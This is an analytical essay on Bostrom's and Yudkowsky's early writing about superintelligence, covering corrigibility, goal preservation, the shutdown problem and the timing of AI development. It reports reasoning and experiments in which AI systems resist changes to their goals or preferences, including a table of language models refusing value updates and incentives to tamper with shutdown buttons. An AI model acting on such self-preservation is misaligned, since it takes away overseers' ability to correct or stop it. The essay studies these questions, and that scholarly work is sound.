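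In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI begins 90 per cent sure that something is friendly. It expects its programmers to object nine times in ten if they think the thing is unfriendly, and to object by mistake once in 10,000 times if it is friendly. After a single objection, the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that the thing is unfriendly. The long-life machine behaves differently under this design. Suppose it thinks friendliness is equally likely to require long life or free choice, and weights the two columns of scores by those probabilities.

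| The machine's view of its goal | Value of keeping it | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that long life is right | 90 | 60 |
| 90 per cent sure, before anybody objects | 83 | 63 |
| After one objection | 20 | 90 |

The uncertain machine, like the certain one, takes the option with the higher expected value. It accepts the change because it treats its makers' objection as information about its goal, so it also has a reason to keep them able to object. Yudkowsky supposed that an AI might have a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asked its programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it did not. The AI could work out that asking would improve its chances without knowing what the programmers would say.

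He illustrated the stages of the design with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI refuses to be corrected, since correction would mean fewer copies. The programmer has tried patching the second so that its real supergoal is his own satisfaction with the goal system, and it prepares to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. The third treats his words as evidence of what a sane version of him would want. It accepts the correction, but it has already converted the Midwest. The fourth also has some rules of caution and has practised on earlier mistakes, so it thinks for a few seconds and asks him before acting.

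The third dialogue is important because its AI is already willing to accept correction. Uncertainty makes a machine open to correction, but uncertainty alone does not make it wait for correction before acting.

### What each design risks

Yudkowsky's design depends on the AI trusting its programmers, but its main evidence that they are trustworthy is their own word. He recognized that this was circular and thought it harmless as long as what they told the AI was true. But an AI that read about human nature might decide that there was at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers were deluded about everything, including their own reliability. It would then never be more than 99.8 per cent sure of anything on their word alone. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might reject nearly everything they had taught it. And if the long-life machine came to believe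 that its makers would object equally often whether it was right or wrong, it would learn nothing from their objections, so the scores would stay at 83 and 63 and it would keep its goal.

A machine can also become too sure. Suppose that after years of study it puts the odds at a million to one in favour of long life being the right goal. A single objection of the same strength would leave it 99 per cent sure, with scores of about 89 for keeping the goal and 60 for switching, so it would refuse to switch, just as a machine with a fixed goal would. That is fine if it has learned the truth, but if it has reasoned its way to a mistake, its makers are no better off than the makers of Bostrom's machine would be.

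Yudkowsky warned of a further failure, in which the "probabilities" are only numbers that certain signals can raise or lower. The AI would then be pursuing the signals themselves, and might take control of whatever its programmers use to tell it that it has done well.

A fixed goal avoids these problems. Nobody can talk the machine out of a good goal, whether by lying to it, by stealing it, or by owning it and wanting to keep the benefits for themselves. Which design is safer depends on how likely the makers are to choose well the first time. Let *p* be that probability, *c* the chance that people fix a correctable machine that starts with a bad goal, and *d* the chance that a correctable machine loses a good one. If a fixed goal never changes, it turns out well with probability *p*. The correctable machine turns out well with probability

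*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, for example, the makers should fix the goal only if they are more than 83 per cent sure it is right. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that programmers would get something wrong, so he had a strong reason to prefer correction. Bostrom gives no estimate of *p*, so he has no basis for recommending a fixed goal.

The two designs are closer than this contrast suggests. Yudkowsky's AI will revise its description of friendliness, but it will not agree to stop caring what friendliness is, for the reasons given in Bostrom's three steps. Bostrom could also say that his explicit top goal is "friendliness" and that the machine should investigate what that means. His remarks on asking a superintelligence what people really intended support this reading. But he never suggests that the machine should doubt its own goal, which is the sharpest difference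 between the essay and its source.

### From reassurance to warning

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the same reasoning to AI systems in general, so what had been reassuring about a friendly machine in 2003 became a warning about all other machines. According to the summary in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he expected any efficient goal-directed system to protect its goal from change, just as it would pursue other convergent subgoals such as gathering resources. Bostrom later called this protection "goal-content integrity". *Institutional AI* (2026) still gives essentially Bostrom's 2003 reason for it, which is that agents are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have those goals in the future.

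Researchers then looked for ways to remove the tendency. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, defines a corrigible agent as one that will not resist when authorised people try to alter its initial goals. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had set a higher standard, with four conditions that Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. The last condition requires a kind of goal preservation, since an agent that can rewrite itself has to want to stay correctable.

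The obvious solution, rewarding the machine for accepting changes, works only if the reward is exactly the right size. Suppose the makers of the long-life machine add a bonus of *b* points whenever it accepts a change they have asked for. Switching on request is now worth 60 + *b*, and carrying on undisturbed is worth 90. If *b* is 20, the machine will try to stop them from asking, and if *b* is 40, it will try to provoke them into asking, perhaps by behaving badly. A bonus of exactly 30 would remove its reason to interfere, but the right figure changes whenever the machine's prospects change.

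The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general result of this kind in 2024, for an agent that can affect whether somebody presses its shutdown button. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it prefers the alternative, it will press the button itself. One of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something revolting he has found on a walk but drops it when asked, so a strong desire can coexist with a willingness to give way. To meet the 2015 conditions, though, a machine must also not evade such instructions by acting where it can't receive them.

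Holtman adds a safety layer to an agent that maximises some measure of value. The layer cancels the agent's incentive to resist changes. He proves that it works in a large class of model worlds and tests it in a simulator. His agents also have an incentive to protect the main parts of the layer, much as Yudkowsky's AI would protect its interest in friendliness. The proof covers only "non-hostile" worlds, and Holtman warns that in other worlds, something might be strong enough to break the layer.

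In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues returned to uncertainty, showing that a robot unsure of what a person wants can have a reason to leave its off switch working, because the person's decision whether to use it is evidence of what the person wants. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's of 2001 and has the same weakness, which is that the robot has less reason to leave the switch working as it becomes surer of what the person wants.

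### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Philosophers have recently attacked the argument itself. On the usual definition, a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends (*Instrumental Rationality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality in this sense does not require anyone to keep her ends.

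In a simplified version of an example from Southan, Ward and Semler, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and the next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. They conclude that she was never instrumentally irrational, because she worked toward the goal while she had it and stopped only after she had lost it.

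A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper answers that she was irrational at the moment she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall blue, and she knowingly chose something that would prevent it. Another commenter traces the disagreement to two ways of adding up the future. If *s_t* is the state of the world at time *t*, an agent might maximise the expected value of either

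- the sum over *t* of *V_now*(*s_t*), which judges every future moment by the values it has now, or
- the sum over *t* of *V_t*(*s_t*), which judges each moment by the values it will have then.

An agent that follows the first formula will protect its values. The long-life machine uses this formula when it compares 90 with 60. Under the second formula, keeping the goal and switching are both worth 90, because after switching the machine would judge the results by free choice, so it has no reason to prefer either. It would do better to adopt a goal that is already achieved, such as wanting the sun to be hot, and score 100. The commenter finds such agents strange, and a company would have little use for one.

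Southan replies that he does not assume the second formula. He claims only that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail by its own standards, because it no longer has that goal when the failure comes. He also agrees that many AIs may judge the future by their present values, but he thinks this would be due to how people build them and does not follow from rationality alone.

If he is right, anybody who expects every possible superintelligence to keep its goals has a problem. The problem is much smaller for Bostrom's 2003 essay, because his argument starts from an agent that evaluates its options by the goals it has when it chooses. Designers who want that property can try to build it in. Bostrom went too far when he called any change of top goal irrational, but his advice about design does not depend on that claim.

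Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection. He quotes Bostrom's 2012 claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Similarly, keeping its values might help an AI achieve them, but it might also value its makers' right to correct it. Sharadin (2025) goes further and argues that neither of two standard accounts of what promoting a goal means supports the frightening conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence.

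Thorstad makes a good objection to predictions about agents in general, but a machine with a single top goal has no other values to restrain it. Bostrom's argument is therefore most reliable for the design he recommends, in which a mistake would also be hardest to correct.

### Experiments on current models

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but researchers have asked language models how they regard changes to their own values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a study that inferred various models' preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers then added outcomes in which one of a model's own preferences would be reversed in the future, and measured whether the model rated a reversal lower when the preference was stronger. Larger models showed more of this pattern, so they were less willing to accept large changes to their values. The researchers say this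 does not show that models actively resist such changes.

The researchers then retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. A model with no influence over its own training cannot prevent a change, even if its preferences are against it, whereas Bostrom was writing about a machine that nobody could overrule.

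Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could write new instructions, test them in trial conversations, adopt them and repeat until it decided to stop. In a third of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned aim. Two Claude models chose to stop in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs, and Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to a 101st version. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the instructions of all six models, even after a hundred rewrites, though the wording changed.

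The models changed only their instructions, which limits what this result shows about goal preservation under self-modification. The same trained network wrote every version, so it is not surprising that the same values recurred. Stroganov also measured the content of the instructions, not the models' behavior.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked this more directly. They told five open models that each was running a record-checking service, and that a proposed update would replace its goal, or its preferences, with different ones that met the team's needs equally well. The operator left the decision to the model. Hao and Ho asked each question 64 times. One model, gpt-oss-120b, usually declined to decide. The others refused the update at the following rates, as percentages of the answers that gave a decision.

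| Model | New goal | New preferences | Restart | New preferences, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 97 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31 | 94 | 6 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55 | 98 | 0 | 57 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 72 | 100 | 100 | 51 |

The restart would have ended the model's running process and handed its work to a new process. Three of the four models usually accepted this but were much more protective of their preferences, so they were not refusing every change.

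The last column shows how easily training can weaken this protectiveness. Hao and Ho trained copies of the models on 1,200 short exchanges in which the model described itself as its whole family of past and future versions. The exchanges contained no wishes or value judgements. Afterwards the models still had preferences, which on Bostrom's account should be reason enough to defend them, but they were far more willing to accept new ones.

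Hao and Ho also asked the models to set up a successor that would replace them, with no backup. The untrained models passed on their current preferences in about 97 per cent of answers on average. When the successor was to replace an unrelated system, they passed on that system's preferences equally often. An agent that keeps its own goal because it wants to achieve it has no such reason to keep another system's goal, so these answers look more like a general habit of leaving preferences unchanged.

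## The case for building superintelligence soon, 2001 to 2026

Yudkowsky's 2001 manuscript and both of Bostrom's papers recommend building a superintelligence early, although all three describe how a badly designed one could kill everyone. If a superintelligence would hold on to a bad goal as firmly as to a good one, its makers have an obvious reason to take their time. But all three argue, as their main reason for hurrying, that molecular nanotechnology was also on its way and that people would have a better chance of surviving it if a friendly superintelligence was already there to help.

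### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI. Machines that copied themselves in less than an hour could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought a few simple precautions would prevent accidents, so he worried mainly about weapons. A Friendly AI could work on defences and refuse to design weapons, whereas success with nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. He also believed AI was the safer of the two technologies, but he called this "logically beside the point" because he cared about which success would help more with the other danger.

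The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that people should give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger. He argued that if most countries banned AI, computers would keep improving until uncooperative states could build AI, then smaller factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He also opposed regulation, because he expected politicians to choose unworkable rules and doubted that a court could check whether a design was friendly. He recommended speeding up whichever technology ought to come first, which he thought would do some good even if only a few people took part.

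In 2002 Bostrom turned this into a general policy, which he called *differential technological development*. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots before the nanobots. He argued that in a world of many independent governments, nobody could fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology, and with self-copying nanobots a single breach could be fatal. But people might still influence the order in which technologies arrive.

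Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to promote, along with surveillance and ways of making people more intelligent. He argued that a superintelligence could advise on policy and would speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the dangerous period between the first destructive nanobots and adequate defences. His main exception was for people who thought it important to reach superintelligence through uploads. They might want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

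In the last paragraph of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argues that somebody will probably build superintelligence sooner or later if it is possible, so people will have to face its risks anyway. If superintelligence comes before nanotechnology and people survive it, it can protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. He concludes that the way to minimise the overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

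### The order of arrival

Suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive two dangers, and the total risk is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36, or 36 per cent.

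More generally, let *s* be the risk from superintelligence and *n* the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, it is *n* + (1 − *n*)*s*, which is higher unless nanotechnology is harmless or superintelligence is certain to kill everyone. Even if the risk were 90 per cent from superintelligence and only 1 per cent from nanotechnology, the totals would be 90 and 90.1 per cent. So Yudkowsky did not need to show that AI was the safer technology.

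The calculation uses the same *s* for both orders, as if a superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever people built it. If they can use the extra time to make it safer, the result may change.

| Assumption | Total risk if superintelligence comes first | Total risk if people wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence carries a 20% risk at any time | 20% | 36% |
| Waiting cuts its risk from 30% to 15% | 30% | 32% |
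| Waiting cuts its risk from 30% to 10% | 30% | 28% |
| Waiting cuts its risk from 30% to 10%, and nanotechnology has only a one-in-ten chance of arriving in the meantime | 30% | 12% |

In the first three rows, nanotechnology is certain to arrive during the wait, and it always carries a 20 per cent risk. Waiting is then better if it cuts the risk of superintelligence from 30 per cent to less than 12.5 per cent.

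The case for hurrying depends on the assumptions that waiting does little to make superintelligence safer and that nanotechnology is close. Bostrom's premise that superintelligence will come sooner or later supports neither assumption, and people could accept it and still choose to wait.

### Whether waiting would help

Yudkowsky defends the main assumption, which Bostrom does not do in either paper. He argues that as computers get faster, building an AI takes less insight, because brute force can replace some of it, but making the AI friendly takes as much insight as before. If AI arrives early, only brilliant researchers will be able to build it, and he hopes they will also be able to make it friendly. If it arrives late, any good hacker might manage it, and eventually somebody might create one by accident. Careless projects that breed their AIs by artificial evolution would also start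 to overtake careful ones. He thinks humanity might then survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

Nanotechnology would bring that situation closer. Yudkowsky cites a design for a one-kilogram computer, built atom by atom, that would perform 10^21 operations a second, about ten thousand times his estimate for a human brain. He thought a single computer with a thousand times the brain's power might be enough for someone to create an AI by accident. On his assumptions, letting nanotechnology come first would make the later superintelligence more dangerous, and the case in the third row of the table could not happen. Bostrom does not make this point, though it is the best reply to anyone who proposes waiting.

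The weakness in Yudkowsky's argument is that people could delay building AI while continuing research on *Friendly* AI. He concludes only that delaying the research would not make friendliness easier to achieve, which is true. He expected to improve his own manuscript "with time and experience", so he did think that time would help. His real reason for not counting on more time was his belief that nobody could hold back the hardware or the other projects.

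Bostrom is less consistent about whether people can hold back a technology. Just before he explains why people would evade bans, he describes a coalition of states that restricts nanotechnology, by force if necessary, until defences are ready. If such a coalition could work, it would also remove the deadline, giving researchers longer to make superintelligence safe. He considers neither this nor whether a coalition might restrict superintelligence in the same way.

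### What a second of delay costs

In the same year as the essay, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much humanity loses by developing advanced technology late. Stars are burning energy that a more advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. He assumes that advanced computers could get 10^42 operations a second out of each star, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support

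10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives, which he gives as about 10^29 a second. For readers who don't believe in simulated people, he also counts only biological humans, at ten billion per star. The loss is then still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, roughly the same expected loss as a 1 per cent chance of extinction. He therefore writes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million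 years, and that reducing this risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

This is compatible with the essay, although it seems to contradict it. In the essay, Bostrom describes benefits that an early superintelligence could bring, such as ending disease and poverty, but his closing argument counts only risks. He recommends speed because he thinks it makes humanity safer. If he was wrong about that, "Astronomical Waste" gives him no other reason to hurry. In the third row of the table, waiting lowers the total risk by two percentage points, which by his reckoning would justify a delay of more than twenty million years. He never made such an estimate, and a modest change in it would turn his recommendation from "as soon as possible" into "not for a very long time".

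Bostrom reached a different conclusion for people who hold a *person-affecting* view, on which morality mainly concerns those who exist now or will exist anyway, and nobody loses by never being born. On this view, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. But some of those people might live long enough to enjoy the new technology, perhaps for billions of subjective years, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. They would lose that prospect if humanity died out or if they died of old age first, so somebody with this view has to balance safety against speed.

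### After the deadline passed

Yudkowsky had expected a mind that could solve protein folding to reach nanotechnology almost at once, by ordering custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories. Programs now predict the shapes of most proteins well, but nobody has built a molecular assembler, though designing a working factory out of proteins is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. The world of 2003 turned out to be closer to the last row of the table than to the first. Bostrom could not have known this, but he could have asked what his advice would be if nanotechnology came late.

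By 2014, when he published *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had changed his mind about the relative size of the dangers. He distinguished *state risks*, which build up for as long as people remain in some situation, such as living with nuclear weapons, from *step risks*, which come with a single transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of the book, he judged the state risks of a world without superintelligence to be low compared with the step risk of creating one.

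In 2014, Bostrom thought that faster computer hardware was probably bad for humanity in the long run. It would bring machine intelligence sooner, let people build it with less understanding, and give small, careless projects a better chance of building it. Yudkowsky had said much the same about hardware in 2001, but he assumed it would keep improving and wanted to win the race against it. Bostrom still thought that the person-affecting view favoured speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

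In 2002 Bostrom used the principle of differential technological development as a reason to promote superintelligence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the 2014 book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, uses the same principle as a reason to slow superintelligence down. Anyone applying the principle must first decide whether a technology will remove more danger than it adds, and Bostrom had changed his mind about that. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, has since examined when such a policy is practical. It credits the idea to the 2014 book, though Bostrom had named it in 2002.

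Bostrom also became more doubtful about uploads. Research on copying brains might produce brain-like AI before an upload, and even if uploads came first, people might have to get through a second transition, from uploads to AI. He still assumed that superintelligence was coming. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014), an article for a general audience, he wrote that it might fail to arrive only if some other dangerous technology or existential disaster destroyed us first.

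The reading guide reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that Bostrom underrated the dangers of waiting. In 2002 Bostrom had thought that the lack of visible alien civilisations was little evidence about our own risks. Amodei argued that whatever stops nearly all civilisations from spreading across the stars is probably not runaway superintelligence, because a machine that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be just as visible as its makers would have been. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, it is more likely to be something that comes before AI, which is a reason to hurry.

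One reader replied that an AI could kill everybody and then never leave its planet. Another thought that the known dangers, even taken together, were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, so the obstacle was probably in our past. If so, the empty sky is no reason to rush. Still, Amodei's argument shows that Bostrom's low estimate of the state risks needed more support, because the estimate could not include dangers that nobody had thought of.

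### Surgery or Russian roulette

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting view and works out how much risk it could justify. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He prefers this comparison to the one critics often make between AI companies and people playing Russian roulette.

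He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, they would have about 1,400. If launching a superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, doing so immediately is better for average life expectancy than never doing it when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If the superintelligence could add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

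The 97 per cent figure applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers reduce the risk, the best delay is usually a few years at most. Long delays make sense in his models only if the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

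The best launch date depends heavily on whose survival counts. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching a superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the risk at launch starts at 30 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and that other dangers have a 0.2 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. Bostrom's formula for average life expectancy and a model like Binder's then give very different dates.

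| Aim | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The longest average life for people alive now | 4.5 years | 19% |
| The best chance that humanity survives | 26 years | 2% |

At the death rate Bostrom assumes, nearly half of the people alive today would die during the longer wait. With the shorter wait, humanity would accept almost a one-in-five chance of extinction, mostly so that those people would not miss the cure. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be worth taking, even for humanity as a whole. He also warned that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

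Bostrom adds that people should generally wait longer for superintelligence if they care less about the distant future or would not risk the life they have for a much longer one. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should want an earlier launch. He also argues that an effective treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence could make it reasonable to wait as long as 50 years, because most people would still be alive at the launch.

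His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a finished system they can test. He would therefore reach that point quickly, then pause, typically for some months or a few years, before putting the system into full use. The plan depends on this burst of progress, which he assumes is plausible but cannot measure. If the finished system were good at hiding its faults, the pause would come when testing was least informative.

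*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not withdraw "Astronomical Waste", which Bostrom cites for the result that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they lower existential risk. In a note at the top of an online version, he explains that he had planned to cover that perspective too but left it out because of the paper's length. When readers questioned his choice in the online discussion, he replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, or that it was the one he would endorse all things considered.

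This did not satisfy Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the paper a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. By Bostrom's reckoning, a man of his age should be more willing than most to take the risk. The accelerationist label fits the first half of Bostrom's slogan better than the second, but AI companies would follow the first half anyway.

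### Calls for a ban

Yudkowsky has moved in the opposite direction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call on nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reports that they propose a treaty with no end date, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has helped prepare for it.

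Yudkowsky called this policy impossible in 2001, but a calculation based on the order in which technologies arrive can support it. If superintelligence carried a 95 per cent risk now and a 50 per cent risk after a long delay, and other technologies added a 20 per cent risk in the meantime, waiting would lower the total risk from 95 per cent to 60 per cent. The proposed ban also takes account of his old objection that a ban on AI would fail because computers would keep improving. He now wants to stop progress in computers and algorithms as well.

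In 2002 Bostrom thought that bans were hardest to enforce on technologies, such as nanobots, that needed no rare materials or large plants. The most advanced AI now needs enormous data centres, so by his test it is easier to control than nanobots would have been. He can imagine the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest centres are idle.

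He is much more worried about a long or permanent ban. Development might continue in secret or in exempt military projects. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and make the next advance more sudden, or allow people to run dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Strict enforcement might prevent that, but it could also lead towards a global police state, and a temporary ban might never end.

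Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause by itself and use its lead to take extra precautions. Nobody has to enforce such a pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. In his models, a pause of months or a few years is often best, but he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

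## 2003 to 2026: reprints, critics and the claim to be first

Bostrom's two papers look like ordinary academic work, with abstracts and reference lists, and the University of Oxford's archive marks "Existential Risks" as peer reviewed. But Bostrom had co-founded the journal that published that paper, and the 2003 essay appeared in a conference volume that few philosophers were likely to read. The claim that the papers were the first on their subject is also doubtful, because scientists had been writing about machines exterminating humanity since at least 1959.

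### A small journal

Bostrom and David Pearce started the *Journal of Transhumanism* in early 1998, and their World Transhumanist Association published it. Bostrom was its first editor and Robin Hanson its second. That October, in *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list that the journal had published two articles and needed experts to referee more. He asked volunteers for a paragraph about their degrees, publications or projects, and said the slowest evaluation so far had taken three weeks. Hanson wanted real peer review, but he sought referees on the list where Bostrom was developing his argument about superintelligence.

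By March 2001 the philosopher Mark Walker had taken over. In *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism*, Walker (2001) promised to judge each paper by the standards of journals in its own field, such as law or engineering. He wanted academics as readers and thought that almost any field could contribute. For instance, a student of medieval theology might have something interesting to say about superintelligence, because theologians had long discussed God's intelligence.

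The word "transhumanism" in the journal's name was a problem for Walker. He had given papers on transhumanism at a congress of Canadian philosophers without using the word. When he used it in conversation afterwards, people got a "glazed look". A friend at the University of Toronto asked whether transhumanists dress in women's clothing. In July 2001 the journal became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, one of the names Bostrom had suggested. Walker admitted that the change was for public relations.

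The journal has since changed its name again. The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History* dates the first change to November 2004, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) took over as publisher. That date is too late, since Walker announced the new name on 19 July 2001, well before "Existential Risks" appeared. Bostrom also co-founded the IEET, with the bioethicist James Hughes.

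The contents page of the Journal of Evolution and Technology lists a single paper in each of the first twelve volumes. "Existential Risks" was volume 9, which Walker (2002) announced in *New Issues of JET* on 8 March, together with volume 8. Volume 10, two weeks later, was Walker's own "Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy". People who edited the journal at some point wrote five of its first ten papers, two by Hanson and one each by Hughes, Bostrom and Walker. The journal reports a historical acceptance rate of roughly 20 per cent. If that held in the early years, ten papers in four years would mean about fifty submissions, or one a month.

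Referees from a small circle can still be honest. Writing as the journal's editor, Blackford said in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2014) that its peer review resembled that of established journals, but that it accepted work they might find too radical or speculative. This openness gave Bostrom somewhere to publish on his subject. But the referees probably let weak points pass, since a referee who already expected uploads and nanobots had little reason to question Bostrom's unexplained ranking or his 25 per cent.

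### The essay's reprints

The 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first appeared in a more obscure place, the proceedings of the Baden-Baden conference. According to Bostrom's web version, it ran on pages 12 to 17 of the second volume of *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making in Humans and in Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear how closely anyone refereed it.

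The reprints made philosophers more likely to find *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* carried it in 2006, and the journal's publisher still has a page for it. In 2009 the philosopher Susan Schneider included it in *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, an anthology for students that also covers time travel.

*A history of transhumanist thought*, Bostrom's history of the movement, came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2005. In 2011, ten years after Walker's awkward conversations, Pearson Longman reprinted the article from his old journal in a textbook for students, *Academic Writing Across the Disciplines*.

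### Machines and extinction before 2002

I. J. Good described the danger in 1959, long before there were any transhumanist journals. He wrote that what he later called an "intelligence explosion" would end in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The best guide to such precedents is the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). Lukeprog is the user name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.

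In his best-known sentence, from 1965, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The quotation in Gizmodo leaves out the condition that follows, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1970 he explained why people could not rely on switching it off. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

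Bostrom's 2002 paper has 104 references, none to Good. The two men valued extinction differently. Good supposed that if machines replaced people and were not conscious, the "zombie world" they left would have a utility of zero. He thought this better than many past societies, which he gave a negative value because most people lived in misery and a few in luxury. Bostrom compares extinction with everything intelligent life might otherwise have become. By his reckoning, a miserable society that could still improve has far more to lose than Good counted.

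The philosopher John Leslie had already catalogued ways humanity could die out in his book *The End of the World* (1996), which Bostrom calls "excellent" in a footnote. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the Times Higher Education review of the book, reproduces Leslie's list, which includes "Disasters connected with computers" among nine kinds of man-made disaster that people often fail to recognise.

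Leslie took computers more seriously than that vague heading suggests. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, called full-sized computers the main threat in the near future, and thought that self-copying nanomachines were probably two or three centuries away. He pointed out that computers helped control nuclear weapons, and that the information systems they ran might break down catastrophically. He also reported that several people working on artificial intelligence thought it might be good if computers replaced everybody, and that at least one expert was working towards this. Yudkowsky in 1998 would have fitted this description fairly well. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, again listed complete replacement by computers among the threats.

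Leslie objected that computers might never be conscious, however clever, so a world of them might contain no lives worth living. He feared people who would welcome human extinction because they were mistaken about minds or ethics, whereas the programmers in Bostrom's scenario want people to flourish but kill them through a mistake about goals.

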